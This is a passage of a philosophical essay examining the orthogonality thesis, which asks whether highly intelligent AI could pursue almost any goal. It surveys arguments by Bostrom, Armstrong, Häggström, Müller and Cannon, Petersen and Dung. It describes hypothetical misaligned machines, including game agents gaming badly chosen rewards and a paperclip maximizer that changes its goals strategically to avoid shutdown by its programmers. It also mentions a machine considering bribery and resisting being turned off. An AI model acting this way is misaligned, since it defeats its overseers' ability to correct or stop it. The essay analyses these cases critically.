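3. It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, and to make it pursue any goal we chose.

A machine's belief that suffering is bad might motivate it a little, but its desire for paperclips might motivate it much more, just as the woman's desire to turn on faucets can outweigh her desire to care only about what is worthwhile.

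If Parfit's followers agree with Chappell that coherent reasoning needn't lead to the truth about what matters, they can accept that an intelligent agent might never acquire the relevant beliefs. Bostrom adds that an agent might plan perfectly well but lack a faculty it needs to understand moral facts fully.

Petersen (2020) notes in *Machines learning values* that a machine that acts as if it valued paperclips above everything else would be no less dangerous if philosophers decided that it had no genuine values. A similar reply could be made to the objection that a system without anything like desires can't have final goals.

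### Possible agents and likely agents

The orthogonality thesis is only about which agents are possible. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply we could easily give a superintelligent agent whatever goal we liked. It also doesn't imply that a randomly chosen goal is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people move from a claim about what is possible to a stronger one, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. This is a fair complaint against anyone who relies on the thesis alone, because showing that an agent is possible doesn't show that it is likely.

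Which agents are likely depends on how people would make them. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers reinforcement learning, which trains a system to score highly on a reward function its designers specify. Designers can choose more or less any reward function, as long as it doesn't give rewards too rarely, and train a system to maximize it very well. Dung cites research from 2016 to 2022 on systems that competently pursued badly chosen rewards. Some game-playing programs, for instance, collected points by moving in circles instead of playing as their designers had intended.

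Dung infers that the reward function determines the system's final goal, in a thin sense of "goal" that only describes patterns in its behavior. On a richer account of goals, the rewards might explain how a goal arose without being what the system wants. The system might instead want something that merely accompanied its rewards, as the woman at the faucet did. This would make its goals harder to predict but no more likely to be worthwhile.

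Dung leaves open whether designers could use such a wide variety of reward functions to train a system that can solve many complex real-world problems. Perhaps only a few kinds of reward would produce such general abilities. If so, highly intelligent agents would tend to have certain goals because of how they learn, not because other goals were irrational.

### Whether an agent would keep its goals

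Bostrom thinks an intelligent agent that began with a strange goal would usually keep it, because giving up the goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it. But he allows for exceptions. An agent might change its goals to win other agents' trust, or because those agents cared what its goals were. It might also change them because it wanted to become compassionate. Or it might drop part of a complicated goal if that part took up too much memory and was unlikely to affect its choices.

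*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the example of trust. In the paper's story, a machine that cares only about paperclips realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, expecting to make more paperclips that way.

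Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the thesis. On the strong version, more or less any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in every environment. On the weak version, they are compatible in at least one environment. The story is a counterexample only to the strong version. An agent much more powerful than all the others wouldn't need anyone's trust and could keep whatever goal it had. At the other extreme, agents competing fiercely with equally powerful rivals might have to abandon almost everything they originally cared about to survive.

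The machine changes its goals because the change serves the goals it already has, not because it discovers that paperclips are worthless. A Humean could readily accept this.

### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Armstrong says in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. It is hard to see how an agent that wanted to be much less efficient could have become highly intelligent, and an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was couldn't function. He therefore sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

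His argument goes roughly like this:

1. We can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, which an agent receives when it brings about what the goal requires.
2. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximizer, would pursue any such goal extremely well. But no actual computer could run it.
3. Imagine an agent with AIXI's impossible resources whose task is to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal.
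4. If the designer could succeed, then an intelligent machine with that goal is possible, even though the designer isn't.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say that for some goals even this designer would fail, and so would a human society with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinary, but the argument doesn't show that the designer would succeed. A Kantian who thinks that every agent must value rational choice would expect the designer to fail for goals that conflict with valuing rational choice.

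Armstrong makes a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the goals of the machines people could build. One of his arguments starts from a person forced at gunpoint to do a pointless task. The victim's final goal is to stay alive, but he may put all his ability into the task to achieve it. Armstrong suggests building a machine with a simple part that sets the task, as the gunman does, and an intelligent part that wants to survive. A rationalist could object that this isn't one agent with a pointless terminal desire, because the intelligent part wants to complete the task only as a means to survival. That seems right, but the machine as a whole would still pursue the task intelligently.

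Another argument concerns an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If people could build one, they could connect it to a less intelligent agent with any goal they liked. The agent would ask about the results of each available action and choose the one that best served its goal. The combination would be superintelligent and would have that goal, so it seems that anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that oracles are possible.

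Armstrong also distinguishes two ways of disagreeing with him. Someone might think that no superintelligence we build could have certain large categories of goals, or that all such machines would converge on a small set of goals. He considers convergence very unlikely, because it would have to happen even if the designers knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. He admits that his arguments are weaker against the first view.

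### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis on Bostrom's definition of intelligence, but question how people use it. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
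3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. A machine would escape human control only if it had general intelligence, something like human intelligence but greater. But the claim that any intelligence can go with any goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

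General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a young child may realize that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Humans can also reflect on their goals and revise them, so Müller and Cannon expect a machine with greater general intelligence could too.

Müller and Cannon then consider a machine that has only instrumental intelligence and wants to win at the board game Go. To threaten anyone, it would have to think about more than the board. It might realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. They ask why a machine that can think of all this couldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Any line between the thoughts it can and can't have seems arbitrary to them.

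### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon had listed four things that an intelligent agent might fail to do about its goals, and Häggström responds to each with final goals in mind:

| What the agent might fail to do | Häggström's response |
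|---|---|
| Be able to reflect on its final goals | It would be able to, since otherwise it wouldn't be superintelligent |
| Actually reflect on them | It sometimes would, but how often is an open question and may depend on its design |
| Revise them after reflecting | It would rarely or never revise them, except in special strategic situations |
| Act on the revised goals | It would act on them, because an AI's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve |

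The important response concerns revising goals. Suppose a machine that wants only paperclips considers whether it would be better to want to preserve ecosystems. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges the two goals by which would lead to more paperclips. That will usually be its current goal. Häggström gives an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine changes its goal, and offers to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it does.

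He also answers the objection that the line between thoughts is arbitrary. The machine could consider any thought a human can, but it wouldn't conclude that they were all true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means only "leading to fewer wins at Go", a machine isn't mistaken when it denies that killing everyone is, other things being equal, bad. Calling it mistaken requires a meaning of "bad" that doesn't depend on the machine's goal.

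This is a good reply to the charge that the argument is invalid. A machine may need to think about almost everything to plan well, and still have no motive to give up its goal. But a rationalist won't accept that an agent can compare goals only by a goal it already has. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-making machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was more worthwhile and switch to that. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would have had a different final goal all along, which was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal of making paperclips is possible.

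The orthogonality thesis holds even if only some intelligent agents could reason as Häggström describes. So a critic has to show that no agent could be highly intelligent while judging everything by its present goal, and the fact that people sometimes revise their goals doesn't show this.

### Petersen on coherence and ethics

Petersen's argument of 2016 is more ambitious, since he tries to show how a machine could begin by wanting paperclips and reason its way to ethics. We can set it out like this:

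1. Designers can't fully specify a complex goal in advance. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves it unclear whether staples count, or clips too flimsy to hold any paper.
2. So the machine must learn what its final goal is.
3. It can do this by looking for the version of the goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
4. To be coherent over time, it must also cooperate with its future selves. Since software can copy itself, there is no sharp line between the machine's future selves and its descendants.
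5. The machine stands in the same relation to its designers as its descendants do to it, so it must take their goals into account too. There is no sharp line between their goals and other people's either.
6. It will therefore look for coherence among everyone's goals, which is ethical reasoning or something close to it.

Step 3 is meant to explain how anyone could learn a final goal. The puzzle is that if a machine corrected its goal by some further standard, meeting that standard would seem to have been its real goal all along. Petersen replies that coherence can guide the machine without being a goal in the ordinary sense. This is plausible for vague goals, and Williams's account of deliberation allows something similar, as when the retired woman decides what would count as being useful.

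Step 5 is the weakest. The machine has a reason to want its descendants to share its goals, because they will then help achieve those goals. It has no similar reason to share its designers' goals. It might know that they wanted paperclips only to hold paper together and not care, just as the woman knows that she first turned on faucets to get a drink and doesn't care.

Even if the machine did seek coherence, the result would depend on the aims it started with. In his 2020 paper, Petersen compares this kind of reasoning to planning the tables at a wedding, where the planner scores how well each pair of guests gets on and looks for the arrangement with the highest total. Different scores would make a different arrangement best. He says an agent couldn't seek coherence purely for its own sake, because coherence has to involve satisfying aims it already has. A machine that gave no weight to other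 people's aims could therefore be coherent while ignoring them.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He also allowed that a machine might have a goal too simple to need learning, such as making clips of an exact size, shape and alloy. In that case, he wrote, "we would still be in serious trouble". By 2020, he was calling the comfort his earlier paper had offered "pretty cold".

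### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Another objection draws on Peter Railton's suggestion, which Dung discusses, that people's moral learning and their other learning depend on each other. Railton supports this partly with evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, a machine that became highly intelligent would by default become good at moral reasoning too. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not moral reasoning. A machine might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and have no desire to do what it recommended.

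To close this gap, a critic needs to connect moral knowledge with motivation. Häggström describes three claims that would do so together:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and admits that it would defeat most of his reasoning about paperclips. He is skeptical of it but doesn't rule it out.

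Dung argues that a connection between moral judgment and motivation would do less to undermine the orthogonality thesis than it seems to. Moral internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41 percent of philosophers who specialize in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. But internalists don't usually deny that a professor of ethics could be completely unmoved by what he teaches. They say that he isn't sincerely making moral judgments. They would say the same about a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, so internalism gives us no reason to think that such a machine is impossible.

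A critic could answer that the machine then lacks some moral knowledge, and so isn't as intelligent as it could be. But it might still predict exactly what a sincere person would say and do, and plan just as well, so on Bostrom's definition the missing knowledge wouldn't make it less intelligent. And even if its moral judgments did motivate it, its desire for paperclips might be stronger. Häggström's third claim rules this out only because it requires the agent to act on what it knows, not just to have some motive to.

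Other critics treat the capacity to tell better from worse as part of intelligence. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum post, holds that a system without it would be only a superhuman narrow optimizer. Defining intelligence this way would make the orthogonality thesis false, but it wouldn't show that such an optimizer is impossible or harmless. Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, goes further and calls the paperclip maximizer a logical contradiction. The essay relies partly on the principle that understanding something requires representing it internally. But a machine could represent what people value in great detail without valuing it, as a poker player can know exactly what an opponent is hoping for and try to prevent it.

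### Which combinations of views threaten the thesis

The Humean view doesn't imply that the orthogonality thesis is true. Perhaps no terminal desire is irrational, but only agents with certain desires, such as curiosity, could learn enough to become highly intelligent. The rationalist view doesn't imply that the thesis is false either. If it is irrational to want only paperclips, a rationalist still has to show that any sufficiently intelligent agent would detect this and change. The result depends on what each view adds about intelligence:

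| View of terminal desires | Further claim about intelligence | Result for the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| None is irrational in itself | Agents can become highly intelligent whatever they want | It stands |
| None is irrational in itself | Only agents with certain desires can become highly intelligent | It fails for goals that leave no room for those desires |
| Some are irrational because their objects aren't worth wanting | Agents can plan well without seeing or caring what is worth wanting | It stands |
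| Some are irrational because their objects aren't worth wanting | Any sufficiently intelligent agent would see what is worth wanting and pursue only that | It fails for every other goal |
| Some conflict with rational agency | No agent can be highly intelligent while its goals conflict with rational agency | It fails for those goals only |

If high intelligence required curiosity, that would be a minor exception to the orthogonality thesis, because a curious machine could still want paperclips. The thesis would be seriously weakened only if the desires an agent needed to learn ruled out most others.

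The rationalist who rejects the thesis most completely thinks that intelligent agents would pursue only what is worth wanting. This view combines Häggström's three claims and extends them from morality to everything worth wanting. But Parfit's argument about future Tuesdays doesn't support this claim about intelligent agents, since he stipulates that the man knows all the relevant facts and remains indifferent.

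The views of Smith and the Kantians fall in between. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, imagines an agent's final goal moving through the space of possible goals until it settles on one. If the orthogonality thesis is true, almost any goal could be stable, whereas if morality is objective, there might be only one stable goal. The number could also be somewhere in between. If no intelligent agent could have a goal that conflicted with rational agency, a machine couldn't settle on turning everyone into paperclips, but it could still want to make paperclips for their own sake, as long as it didn't interfere with people's ability to reason and choose.

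Smith and the Kantians would also have to show that the conflict they describe makes an agent worse at predicting and planning. If the Kantian argument works, someone who values his own ends but not other people's capacity to choose may be inconsistent. But he might still be very good at getting what he wants, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.
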